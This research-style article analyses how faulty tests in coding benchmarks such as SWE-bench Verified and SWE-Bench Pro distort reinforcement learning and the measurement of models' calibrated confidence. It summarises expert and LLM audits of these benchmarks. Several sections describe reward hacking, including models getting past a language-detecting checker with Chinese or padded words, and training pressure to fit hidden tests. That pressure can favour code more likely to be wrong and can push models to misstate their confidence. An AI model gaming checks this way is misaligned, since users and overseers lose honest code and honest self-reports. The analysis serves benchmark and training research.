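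Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, dropped the assumption that errors are random. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the model's output, so that a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers, and put faults into the program that checked the answers. Because they knew the right answers, they could track the models' true performance throughout.

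One fault made the checker reject correct answers that contained a common mathematical formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark, then learned the arithmetic and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. A more extreme fault made it reject every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector, but both still learned to add. False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", learning stalled at a mediocre level, and when the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero.

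So systematic false negatives mainly delayed learning, but only because the models found a way around them. In the language experiment, accuracy recovered, though the models answered in Chinese, which nobody had asked for. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker instead rejects every answer from some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, because it provides no useful signal. Many overly specific tests are closer to this case, because practice doesn't reveal the exact wording a test requires for a warning. The study used hand-made faults and simple arithmetic, and leaves code generation to future work.

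Suppose a model makes eight correct attempts at a task and the tests reject all of them. Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, every attempt earns 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. If the reward also subtracts the Brier score, each attempt earns −*q*², where *q* is the model's stated confidence. An attempt with a confidence of 0.95 gets −0.90, and one with 0.6 gets −0.36. These rewards differ only because of the stated confidence, so GRPO can train the model to be less confident in correct code without teaching it anything about programming.

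### What happens to the code

The tests also affect which code the model submits. A model with chance *p* of passing has an expected reward of *p*² under Damani and colleagues' scheme if it states that chance truthfully. Their proof that the reward favours the submission most likely to succeed still holds, but success here means passing the tests rather than being correct.

Suppose an issue has two reasonable readings, and in tasks like this one the tests encode the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. If the model can implement either one perfectly, the first earns 0.7² = 0.49 on average and the second earns 0.3² = 0.09, so the model should always submit the first.

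The model gets no extra reward for telling the user that there were two readings. The reward depends only on the label and the stated probability, and a note such as "I assumed you wanted the argument to work, not to disappear" changes neither. If the model stops to ask instead of writing a fix, the tests fail and the highest reward it can get is 0, which it gets by stating a 0% chance of success. It would get a higher reward by implementing even the less likely reading.

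The pressure to match the tests comes mainly from using them as the reward, not from the confidence score. A plain reward for passing would give 0.7 and 0.3, which is the same gap of 0.4. Adding a reward for honesty does not reduce this pressure.

That pressure can also favour worse code. Suppose one solution has a 95% chance of being correct, but its style gives it only a 50% chance of passing the tests even if it is correct. Another has a 70% chance of being correct and a 90% chance of passing if it is. Their overall chances of passing are 0.475 and 0.63, so their expected scores are about 0.23 and 0.40. To maximise its expected score, the model should submit the second solution, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

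When a test checks incidental details, the same pressure leads the model to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues followed one group of eight training attempts at pandas-53409, the task whose test requires the project's own warning message. All eight attempts added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the project's message, and four others failed only the test for it. The training step therefore favoured reproducing the message, even though its wording made no difference to the repair.

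Removing the reward for passing and keeping only the Brier score would not solve the problem. The expected penalty for an accurate report is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for the likelier of the two readings but zero for a submission that is certain to fail. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they instead applied the score only to the output after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for their full method. This keeps the confidence score from directly affecting the code, but a model trained this way on hidden tests would still learn to predict the test results.

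### Is the label simply answering another question?

If the model is actually asked whether the hidden tests will pass, every label is right, and 0.54 is the truthful answer in the first example. Such a forecast can be useful, for instance to a maintainer deciding whether to run a slow test suite.

If a trainer asks whether the code works but scores the answer against the tests, the model learns to report the probability that the tests will accept the code. Most users have no hidden tests, so a user who hears "54%" will take it as doubt about the code. The user can't convert that figure into the probability that the code works without knowing the acceptance rate the model assumed. Changing the question doesn't affect which code the model chooses, because *p*² is the same whatever the question is.

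If a trainer asks about the tests, a model might still keep a separate judgement of the code and give it when asked. Bottman and Oblomkov have some evidence that a model can retain a judgement it no longer reports. In one of their logic tasks, training led models to call nearly every statement provable. Yet a simple classifier that they had fitted to the model's internal activations before this training could still rank a random pair of one provable and one unprovable statement correctly 92–99% of the time. The same may or may not hold for a model's judgement of its own code, and a model would still have to learn whether a user wants that judgement or a prediction about the tests.

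### Is guessing the likeliest reading good engineering?

Developers constantly work from vague requests and usually build what the customer most likely meant. If the tests encode one reading of a request 70% of the time and users want that reading 70% of the time, a model that always implements it will satisfy as many users as it can without asking what they meant. Its stated confidence of 0.7 is then a fair estimate of the chance that the user will be satisfied. This defence of hidden tests is largely right for readings that users care about.

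It depends on the two frequencies being similar, and other users may not want the same thing as an open-source project's contributors. For example, a company with its own library might prefer to make an argument like `copy` work.

Good engineers also ask which reading the user wants. Suppose a user gains 1 from the reading they wanted and nothing from the other, and having to answer a question reduces their gain by *k*. Guessing is worth 0.7 to the user and asking is worth 1 − *k*, so asking is better whenever *k* is less than 0.3. Under the training reward, guessing earns 0.49 and asking earns nothing. Even when asking is impractical, a sentence about the alternative reading would help the user, but it would not affect the reward.

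The defence fails altogether for incidental details, such as the name `get_annotation` or the exact wording of a warning, because guessing them correctly raises the pass rate without improving the code.

Some details fall in between, such as what the form in django-16667 shows after a user enters an oversized year, which the user might conceivably care about. But most agents followed the widget's existing treatment of invalid dates, as a reviewer would normally ask. Rewarding them for returning the required "0-0-0" instead would teach them to ignore the surrounding code.

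### What measured overconfidence consists of

Wrong labels distort the measurement of a model's honesty as well as its training. Researchers can measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of submissions that pass from the average stated probability. True overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share that is *correct*. The two shares are related by

share that passes = share correct − share correct but rejected + share wrong but accepted,

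and substituting this into the first definition gives

measured overconfidence = true overconfidence + share correct but rejected − share wrong but accepted.

The last two terms are shares of all submissions, so they differ from 1 − *a* and *f*. In the example with *a* = 0.6, the tests reject 40% of correct code, and that rejected code makes up 36% of all submissions.

A truthful model in that example states 0.9 confidence and passes the tests 54% of the time. It appears overconfident by 36 percentage points, but only because the tests reject correct code. After training on those labels, it states 0.54 and appears perfectly calibrated, though it now understates its real chance of being correct by 36 points.

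Both kinds of error are usually present. Suppose a model's average stated probability is 80%, 60% of its submissions pass, 15% of all submissions are correct but rejected, and 5% are wrong but accepted. Then 70% of its code is correct, and its true overconfidence is 10 points rather than the measured 20. If the two error shares were swapped, the test results could be the same, but only 50% of the code would be correct and the true overconfidence would be 30 points.

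The identity holds for any subset of submissions, such as those with a stated confidence of about 90%. The errors can cancel overall without cancelling in each subset, so a model's confidence could be accurate on average but too low on strictly tested tasks and too high on loosely tested ones. Test results alone can't separate the terms, because a rejected submission looks the same whether or not it is correct. To separate them, somebody has to examine the submissions or the tests.

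## What expert reviewers found

Once in 2024 and twice in 2026, OpenAI had professional developers look for faulty tests and task descriptions in coding benchmarks. The developers counted faulty tasks rather than wrong labels, so their percentages don't translate directly into acceptance rates.

### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers screen 1,699 randomly sampled SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had rated. The developers didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with each one. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a later attempt to automate such screening, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours.

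Three developers rated each task separately, with access to the reference fix and the tests. They used the two 0-to-3 scales in OpenAI's instructions, one for the clarity of the issue and one for the fail-to-pass tests. Oliva and colleagues summarise a 2 on the test scale as meaning that the tests reject several reasonable solutions, and a 3 as meaning that they are far too narrow, too broad or out of line with the issue.

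OpenAI treated a 2 or 3 as severe and used the worst of the three ratings, so one developer could remove a task by giving a 2 or 3 on either scale or by reporting some other major problem. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions, 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3% failed the screening overall. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining 540 or so tasks. It kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

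The two complaints often concerned the same task. The shares of tasks with each complaint add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of tasks failed the screening, so at least 31.1% must have had both, or about four fifths of the tasks with unclear descriptions. The overlap makes sense, because a developer who notices two readings of an issue can also see that the tests accept only one of them.

Some evidence suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks. With the best open-source set-up, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of this rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Removing unfair tasks would have that effect, but so would removing tasks that were harder than the developers' time estimates suggested.

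### How often the annotators agreed

Keeping the worst of three ratings makes faults look more common than a typical annotator thinks they are. If each annotator independently objects to a fair task 10% of the time, at least one of the three will object 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). But this method also lets few bad tasks through. If each annotator overlooks a certain fault 30% of the time, all three overlook it only 2.7% of the time. The method was sensible for OpenAI, which wanted 500 good tasks and had plenty to choose from. The company described the filter as probably overzealous.

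OpenAI released the individual ratings, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses them to test an automated reviewer. The paper reduces each rating to severe or not severe and keeps only the tasks on which all three annotators agreed. The results below combine its counts with OpenAI's percentages.

| Of 1,699 tasks | Description too unclear | Tests may reject valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
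| At least one annotator objected | about 650 (38.3%) | about 1,040 (61.1%) |
| All three objected | 61 (3.6%) | 321 (18.9%) |
| The annotators disagreed | 589 (34.7%) | 718 (42.3%) |

All three annotators objected in fewer than a tenth of the tasks that OpenAI counted as unclear and in just under a third of those it counted as having unfair tests.

Oliva and colleagues measured agreement on the same annotations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for clarity (0.21 in another part of their paper). They regard anything below about 0.66 as poor. Alpha was lower for clarity even though the annotators were unanimous more often. Most of them found most issues clear, so they would often have agreed by chance.

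These figures also allow a rough estimate of what a majority vote would have found. When three annotators split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so splits on 42.3% of tasks mean disagreement in about 28.2% of pairs. An alpha of 0.41 means that this was 59% of the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators object to a share *r* of tasks at random, two of them will disagree on 2*r*(1 − *r*), so

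2*r*(1 − *r*) ≈ 0.282 / 0.59 ≈ 0.478,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.39. The average annotator thus objected to the tests in about 39% of tasks, and combining this with the table suggests that a majority objected in about 38%. The same calculation for clarity gives a majority in 12–14% of tasks. Both estimates assume that Oliva and colleagues computed alpha on ratings reduced in the same way.

In the 2024 data, the share of tasks whose tests may reject valid solutions ranges from 19% to 61%, depending on how many annotators must object. The narrowest count, by Aggarwal and Hu, includes only tasks in which all three annotators objected to the tests, considered the issue clear and reported no other major problem. They found 112 such tasks, or 6.6% of the sample. In most of the 321 tasks with unanimous objections to the tests, at least one annotator also found the issue unclear or reported another major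 problem.

The true rate could still be 61% or higher, because annotators also missed faults. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that two of its authors checked the unanimous verdicts against OpenAI's criteria. They removed 148 tasks that the annotators had passed, most because the tests required an exact error message missing from the description and a few because the two authors couldn't agree on them. The annotators had unanimously passed about 660 tasks, so roughly a fifth of those approvals looked doubtful. The annotators also applied the criterion inconsistently, since they did object to django-15869, where the tests require the exact text of a deprecation warning.

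The paper also covers Multi-SWE-bench, a similar collection in seven other programming languages, where two annotators rated each of 2,456 candidate tasks. They agreed about the tests in 86% of tasks, compared with about 72% of annotator pairs in OpenAI's data. Both annotators objected to the tests in at least 458 tasks, or 19%. That is close to the unanimous rate for SWE-bench, even though unanimity here required only two people. The authors' check removed another 384 of these tasks.

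Before turning to automation, Oliva and colleagues tried to increase agreement by preparing reviewers better. Seven software-engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, studied OpenAI's published ratings for a week and met daily to settle conflicts. They then rated 840 tasks from SWE-Gym over seven weeks, with two people on each task and at least one meeting a week. Alpha ranged from −0.01 to 0.39 for the test ratings and from 0.24 to 0.46 for the clarity ratings. Agreement on the tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length, and lowest in a week with a project whose subject they knew poorly. Knowing the project seems to help more than knowing the rating scale, plausibly because much of what an issue leaves out is in the surrounding code.

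### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported.

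The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and enforced implementation details. In 26 (18.8%), they were too wide and checked functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI states in its summary that all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct submissions, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the 75 tasks (54%) with narrow or wide tests.

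These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because unfair tests make a model fail and a sample of frequently failed tasks will therefore contain an unusually large share of them. Even if all 362 tasks outside the sample were sound, the 82 faulty tasks would still be 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If one in twenty of those 362 were faulty too, the share would be 20%.

The other 362 tasks are probably better than the 138, but o3's success doesn't prove that their tests are fair. A model can make the same arbitrary choice as the original contributor, or remember it from training. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. A task may also be easy to pass because its tests accept wrong code, and reviewers of failed tasks will rarely find such tests.

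*SWE-bench Verified*, a page on which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it runs the benchmark, mentions a much lower earlier estimate of 5–10% errors, or 25 to 50 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's engineers found 82 tasks with errors in little more than a quarter of the benchmark. The two may have used different thresholds for an error, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs network access. A correct submission to such a task can fail even if the test and the description are both fair. The reviewers' categories don't cover these false negatives.

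All 82 faulty tasks had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three annotators on each task had given its description or tests a severe rating. The screening discarded two thirds of the tasks, yet at least one in six of those it kept was faulty. The later engineers may have found more faults because twice as many of them reviewed each task, and perhaps because a strong model had struggled with the tasks they reviewed.

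Suppose that the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests reject every correct submission and all the others accept every one. If a model's code were equally likely to be correct on every task, the average acceptance rate for its correct code would be 0.85. Acceptance would depend entirely on the task, and this unevenness would reward the model for recognising unfair tests. Training tasks can be worse. Large training collections usually haven't had three developers read every task, so the 2024 figures for unscreened SWE-bench tasks are probably a better guide to them than the figures for SWE-bench Verified.

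### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after reviewing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks that might be broken, based on the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews then covered these 286 tasks.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its repository, where they could run the tests and study how models had failed. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference fix before seeing the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further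 review. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two.

The engineers upheld 87% of the filter's objections, but they did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Both figures therefore leave out any faults the filter missed, and the close agreement between the reviews doesn't indicate how many there were.

OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Faros AI, which sells evaluations of coding agents, reports in its blog post *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* that overly strict tests were the most common category. The engineers' judgement overlapped with the agents' review in 74% of the cases where the agents assigned a category. The engineers chose several categories for the same task more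 often than the agents did.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which are too lenient. The engineers most often named low coverage as the problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. If all those tasks were among the ones judged broken, subtracting them leaves 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents. So the engineers and agents found similar numbers of tasks with faults that can produce false negatives, and most of the gap between their totals comes from low-coverage tests.

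This still doesn't mean that correct code always fails on a quarter of the tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, so the best model failed only 19.7%. Even if all of these failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed other tasks that the reviewers had judged broken, which by the engineers' count make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests could account for at most 9.4 points of that, so the model would have passed at least 5% of the benchmark's tasks despite a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description.

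### Are the tests mainly too strict or too lenient?

Other reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro have identified a different main fault. In February 2026, just after OpenAI had recommended the benchmark, an independent auditor used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common problem was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB requires that people can register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. The audit also found tests that reject correct code. The tests for a task from the project flipt came from a version that implemented the operator "is not one of" incorrectly, so a correct operator fails.

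The direction matters for training honest self-assessments because the two kinds of error distort measured overconfidence in opposite ways.

The reviewers disagree partly because they chose their tasks differently. OpenAI's February audit started from tasks that o3 often failed, which almost entirely excluded tasks with lenient tests. The July filter was based partly on models' failures, so it may have had the same bias. A random sample would not. When Dan and colleagues prepared their repair of SWE-Bench Pro, the tasks they flagged also depended heavily on where they started. An audit of the descriptions, tests and reference fixes flagged 161 tasks, and an audit of why models had failed flagged 54. Only 15 tasks were in both groups.

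The reviewers also asked different questions. OpenAI's 2024 scale for rating tests covered only whether they might reject valid solutions. Annotators who noticed that wrong code could pass had to report it in a free-text field for other major problems. The campaign therefore has no figure for lenient tests to compare with the 61.1% for unfair ones, and it can't show which was more common.

The descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro complicate the comparison further. They list requirements and interfaces, and Aggarwal and Hu note that these often state the names and messages that the tests check. This makes the tests fairer, but it can also make them look less complete. Suppose the tests check ten details that an issue never mentions, and a benchmark builder adds all ten to the description, along with ten more from the reference fix. This removes the reason for calling the tests too strict, but a reviewer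 could now call them too lenient because no test checks the other ten requirements. The independent audit found many such untested requirements, so its two most frequent complaints, lenient tests and inflated requirements, partly overlap.

An untested requirement produces false positives only when a model gets it wrong, so a count of lenient tests is as poor a guide to the number of wrong labels as a count of strict ones. OpenAI counted low coverage only where it considered the task broken, which is a higher bar than finding a requirement without a test.

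Running the tests on models' submissions comes closer to measuring that number. In May 2026, the company Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. CodingFleet, a site about coding tools, reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from the benchmarks, ran models on them and arrived at a 32% "verifier error rate" for SWE-Bench Pro. This rate doesn't show how many of the errors were rejections of correct code, and 30 tasks is a small sample. Datacurve also had an interest in the result. The following month, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, The Decoder reports.

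Two reviewers can report similar rates but object to different tasks. Wang and colleagues compared their automated checker with the SPICE tool, which applies OpenAI's 2024 criteria, on 644 tasks from SWE-Gym. SPICE flagged 143 tasks and their checker flagged 281, with 78 in common. If the tools had flagged tasks independently, about 62 would have overlapped by chance. The tools check for partly different problems. For example, Wang and colleagues' checker flagged one task because the reference fix itself broke something, which SPICE's criteria don't cover.

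### What reading can establish

The 2024 annotators judged each test by imagining solutions it would reject. This is often convincing. The test for pylint-4551, for example, imports a function whose name doesn't appear in the issue, so it is clear without running any code that other fixes will fail. The method is less convincing when the imagined solution might not work in practice, or when the surrounding code leaves only one sensible choice. Annotators can also miss a solution that a model would write, which is one way three of them can approve an unfair test.

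False positives are easier to prove than false negatives. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a single wrong submission that passes a test shows the test is too weak, whereas a submission that fails may simply be wrong. To show that the failure is a false negative, someone has to show that the submission does what an informally worded description asks for.

Faros AI scored 509 submissions to about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with checklists based on each repository. Of these, 152 failed the tests despite scoring above the average for submissions that passed. A language model then classified each of the 152, using the submission, the reference fix, the description and the test results. As a control, the company scored the reference fixes on the same checklists, because a low score would mean the checklist was at fault.

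About 23% of the 152, or 35 submissions, appeared to be valid solutions with a different design from the reference fix. Another 47% had found the right cause and most of the repair but failed on something incidental, such as a broken import. The rest included submissions that broke existing behaviour, unfinished code and two cases with a bad checklist. Most of the 152 were therefore not clear false negatives, even though these failed submissions had looked better than the average successful one. A language model made these judgements in a single reading, and Faros AI sells the scoring method, so the 23% is only a rough figure. The company also says that strict tests are easier to notice with several attempts side by side, which is plausible because comparing attempts shows which choices the description left open.

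Faros AI also tried to find broken tasks by looking for cases where its scores and the tests disagreed. This didn't work because the scores include partial credit, so they also disagree with pass-or-fail tests on sound tasks.

A reviewer who suspects that a test is too strict can write an alternative fix and run it. Zhang and colleagues required this in their audit of SWE-Gym, where language models could call the tests too strict only after producing a fix that the tests rejected. Running the fix shows that the tests reject it, but reviewers must still judge whether it is a reasonable answer to the description. In 128 of the 1,091 tasks in which the audit reported false negatives, only one of its two families of models upheld the verdict.

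## What automated audits found when they loosened the tests

A program can easily expose weak tests by leaving one block of changes out of the reference fix and running the tests on the rest. If the tests all pass, they probably accept an incomplete fix. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 106 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, in which the official checks for 36 tasks gave a full score to a reference fix with a block missing.

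There is no equivalent recipe for overly specific tests. A program could reword the reference fix without changing its behaviour, but most overly specific tests would accept the result. They reject code that behaves differently in details the description leaves open, and somebody has to read the description to know which details those are. *Veritas* also covers MCP-Atlas, a benchmark where a language model grades the answers, and the model rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks. Paraphrasing a correct answer keeps it correct because the meaning doesn't change, whereas a fix that behaves differently from the reference may be wrong.

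Aggarwal and Hu therefore had two language models read tasks and flag those with overly specific tests. They then loosened the flagged tests and regraded patches (agents' edits to the code) that had failed the original versions.

### Two models as judges

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged each task separately, using the same instructions. Each model listed everything the fail-to-pass tests require and marked each requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or open. For every open requirement, the model had to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why there was none. It then scored the task from 1 to 4. A task was flagged only if both models scored it 3 or 4.

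Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' errors on tasks that people had already assessed. The known faulty tasks were the 112 from OpenAI's 2024 screening in which all three annotators objected only to the tests, and 75 from SWE-Bench Pro that a later project had repaired because their tests were too narrow.

The 157 tasks known to be sound came from SWE-bench Verified. All three annotators had approved each task's tests, and at least 90% of the 30 highest-ranked systems on the public leaderboard had solved each task. The systems' patches also had to differ from one another, because identical patches would not show that the tests accept alternative solutions.

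Aggarwal and Hu developed the instructions on 138 of these 344 tasks, then froze them and ran the judges once on the other 206.

| | Known faulty tasks flagged | Known sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges agree | 89% | 4% |
| Claude alone | 89% | 4% |
| GPT alone | 94% | 18% |

Requiring both models to agree removed most of GPT's false alarms, but Claude alone did just as well. The pair caught 97% of the faulty SWE-bench tasks and 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, where the descriptions are longer and specify more of what the tests check.

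The exact instructions had only a modest effect. On the 138 development tasks, the judges caught 81% of the faulty ones with the full instructions and 72% with a single paragraph that named the four scores without defining them. Showing them the reference fix changed the verdict on five tasks, about as many as the six that changed when the same instructions were run again.

The judges agreed less on ordinary tasks than on these clear cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82 on the 206 test tasks but 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

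The 89% also includes any faulty task that the judges flagged for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) introduces Task Verification Bench, a collection of defects that benchmark builders acknowledged when they released updated versions. An auditor sees only the original task and has to identify the actual defect. On this benchmark, counting any objection as a success overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points, and an agent based on GPT-5.4 identified only 35–60% of the defects. The overstatement is probably smaller for Aggarwal and Hu's judges, because they were looking for a single kind of fault, but nobody has measured it.

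### How many tasks they flagged

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

Some of those flags will be wrong, and the judges will have missed some faulty tasks. If a share *s* of SWE-bench Verified is faulty and the validation rates apply, then

0.89*s* + 0.04(1 − *s*) = 0.234,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.23. With the 97% detection rate for SWE-bench tasks, it would be 0.21. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the 23% needs little correction, provided that the judges are as accurate on borderline tasks as on clear ones.

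The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro, with a detection rate of 78%, gives 42%. This estimate is much less reliable because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they could treat as known to be sound, so the 4% false-positive rate comes from the other benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers found faults that can cause false negatives in roughly 24% of the Pro tasks. If that is the true rate, the judges must be flagging about 22% of the sound tasks. This is possible, since the judges can't see the repository and flag a test if it rejects any reasonable alternative, however rare. The reviewers may also have missed faults.

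On SWE-bench Verified, the judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 top systems solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved. On average, the systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The judges also flagged 58% of the tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour, but only 13% of those expected to take less than 15 minutes. Even among these quickest tasks, the systems solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

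None of this shows that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu went on to test them.

### Loosening the tests

The 30 systems had 2,434 failures on the flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu kept the patches that failed at least one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass test, because a patch that breaks existing behaviour would still be faulty under looser tests for the new behaviour. This left 2,186 patches (90%), spread over 108 tasks. On tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 51% of the failures qualified, so failed patches on flagged tasks were much less likely to have broken existing behaviour.

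Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It saw the description, the tests, the reference fix and the judges' objections, but none of the agents' patches, so it couldn't tailor the tests to them. It could loosen the tests only where the description leaves the behavior open. For example, it could replace an exact error message with a check on the type of exception, or accept a list in any order. It could empty a test if the whole test covered something nobody had asked for. It could not add, rename or delete tests, and it could decline to edit a task's tests if it disagreed with the judges.

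An edit was valid only if it met three conditions:

1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the unfixed code. Otherwise the tests would no longer detect any problem.
2. The reference fix passes all the tests.
3. Patches that solved the original task still solve the edited one. This catches edits that accidentally add a requirement.

When an edit failed a check, the model saw the test output and could try again, up to three attempts in total.

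Finally, Aggarwal and Hu ran the failed patches against the loosened tests. They also reran the original tests and counted a patch as newly passing only if its published failure recurred. A failure that did not recur might have come from the system that ran the tests.

The model produced valid edits for 93 of the 108 tasks, typically changing about 11 lines. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 69%, which is wide for so many patches because patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together. The 61% counts every patch for the tasks without a valid edit as a failure. Among the patches that were regraded, 72% passed.

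In the other 15 tasks, the model declined because it judged that the tests matched the description. Claude Opus 5.5 had been one of the judges, so it was reversing its own verdict, this time with access to the reference fix. Those 15 are 14% of the 108 tasks, similar to the share of false alarms that the validation results predict. Wrongly flagging 4 in 94 sound tasks would produce about 16 bad flags among the 117. The match may be luck, since that rate is based on only four wrongly flagged tasks.

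### Why the experiment needed controls

More patches pass looser tests even when the original tests were fair. For example, deleting a reasonable check for negative numbers lets code that mishandles them pass. The 61% therefore means little unless we know what happens when the same model loosens fair tests.

For this comparison, Aggarwal and Hu used the tasks that neither judge had flagged. 79 of these tasks had qualifying failed patches, with 417 patches in total. They told the editing model that reviewers had found the tests fine, but that it must still loosen the one requirement that a correct fix written differently would be most likely to miss. After these edits, 29% of the patches passed.

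Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 newly passing patches behind that 29%. Aggarwal and Hu inspected two to four patches from each. In four of the five, those patches fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered. So the forced edits had mostly allowed incomplete code to pass. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches passed.

The 61% and 29% are not quite comparable, because the model was given the judges' objections for one group and an order to loosen something for the other. In another control, the model got the same instructions for both groups, with no objections and with permission to decline. It declined all 79 unflagged tasks, so no patches newly passed there, but it edited 82 of the 108 flagged tasks.

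| | Flagged, with objections | Flagged, without objections | Unflagged, forced to edit | Unflagged, free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 108 | 79 | 79 |
| Tasks with a valid edit | 93 | 82 | 76 | 0 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 2,186 | 417 | 417 |
| Share that newly pass | 61% | 49% | 29% | 0% |
| Tasks where no patch newly passes | 22 | 40 | 60 | 79 |

The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5 had already approved the unflagged tasks as a judge, and declining to edit them largely repeated that judgment. Aggarwal and Hu also excluded the 87 tasks on which the judges disagreed, because they had used them to develop the editing instructions. This makes the two groups easier to separate than flagged and unflagged tasks in general. The forced control gives a less favorable result but depends less on the model's own judgment of the tests.

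Flagged and unflagged tasks differ most among those that none of the 30 systems had solved. In this set, 545 of 745 regraded patches (73%) passed the loosened tests on flagged tasks, but none of 30 passed after forced edits to the tests on unflagged tasks. Weakening a test did not by itself make failing patches pass on these hard tasks, although 30 patches is a small sample.

### Why a newly passing patch may still be wrong

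In pylint-4661, the original test requires the cache directory, although the user named `~/.local/share`. The loosened test accepts any absolute path that contains the name pylint, except the old `~/.pylint.d` and locations directly inside the home directory. All 30 patches that had failed now pass, including one that uses exactly the location the user named. But a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, which nothing in the issue supports.

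This edit met all three conditions. The conditions ensure that the new tests still reject the unfixed code and accept patches that passed before, but they allow tests that are looser than the description warrants.

The importance of a deleted requirement can also be hard to judge. In django-12308, a user wanted Django's administration pages to show a read-only JSON field as valid JSON, and proposed calling the field's `prepare_value` method. One of the original checks uses a dictionary with a tuple as a key, which JSON cannot represent, and expects it to appear in Python's notation. The edited tests drop this check, and all 20 regraded patches pass. One of them follows the user's proposal but raises a `TypeError` on that dictionary. The field could never have stored such a value, so the error may never occur in practice, though a cautious maintainer might still want the page to handle it.

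If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45. Forced edits to the unflagged tasks would add only 2 to 6. Aggarwal and Hu call the larger gains an upper bound on the credit that systems lose to overly specific tests, because some newly passing patches may be wrong in the part that the tests no longer check. The bound covers only the requirements that the model loosened, so other correct patches could still be failing overly specific tests that the judges missed.

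### How many labels could be wrong

These gains and the published scores give a rough limit on wrong labels. Thirty systems and 500 tasks give 15,000 results, of which 11,162 are passes. If all 1,331 newly passing patches are correct, they account for 35% of the failures and 8.9% of all results. False negatives of this kind could therefore make a truthful model look overconfident by up to about 9 percentage points on this benchmark.

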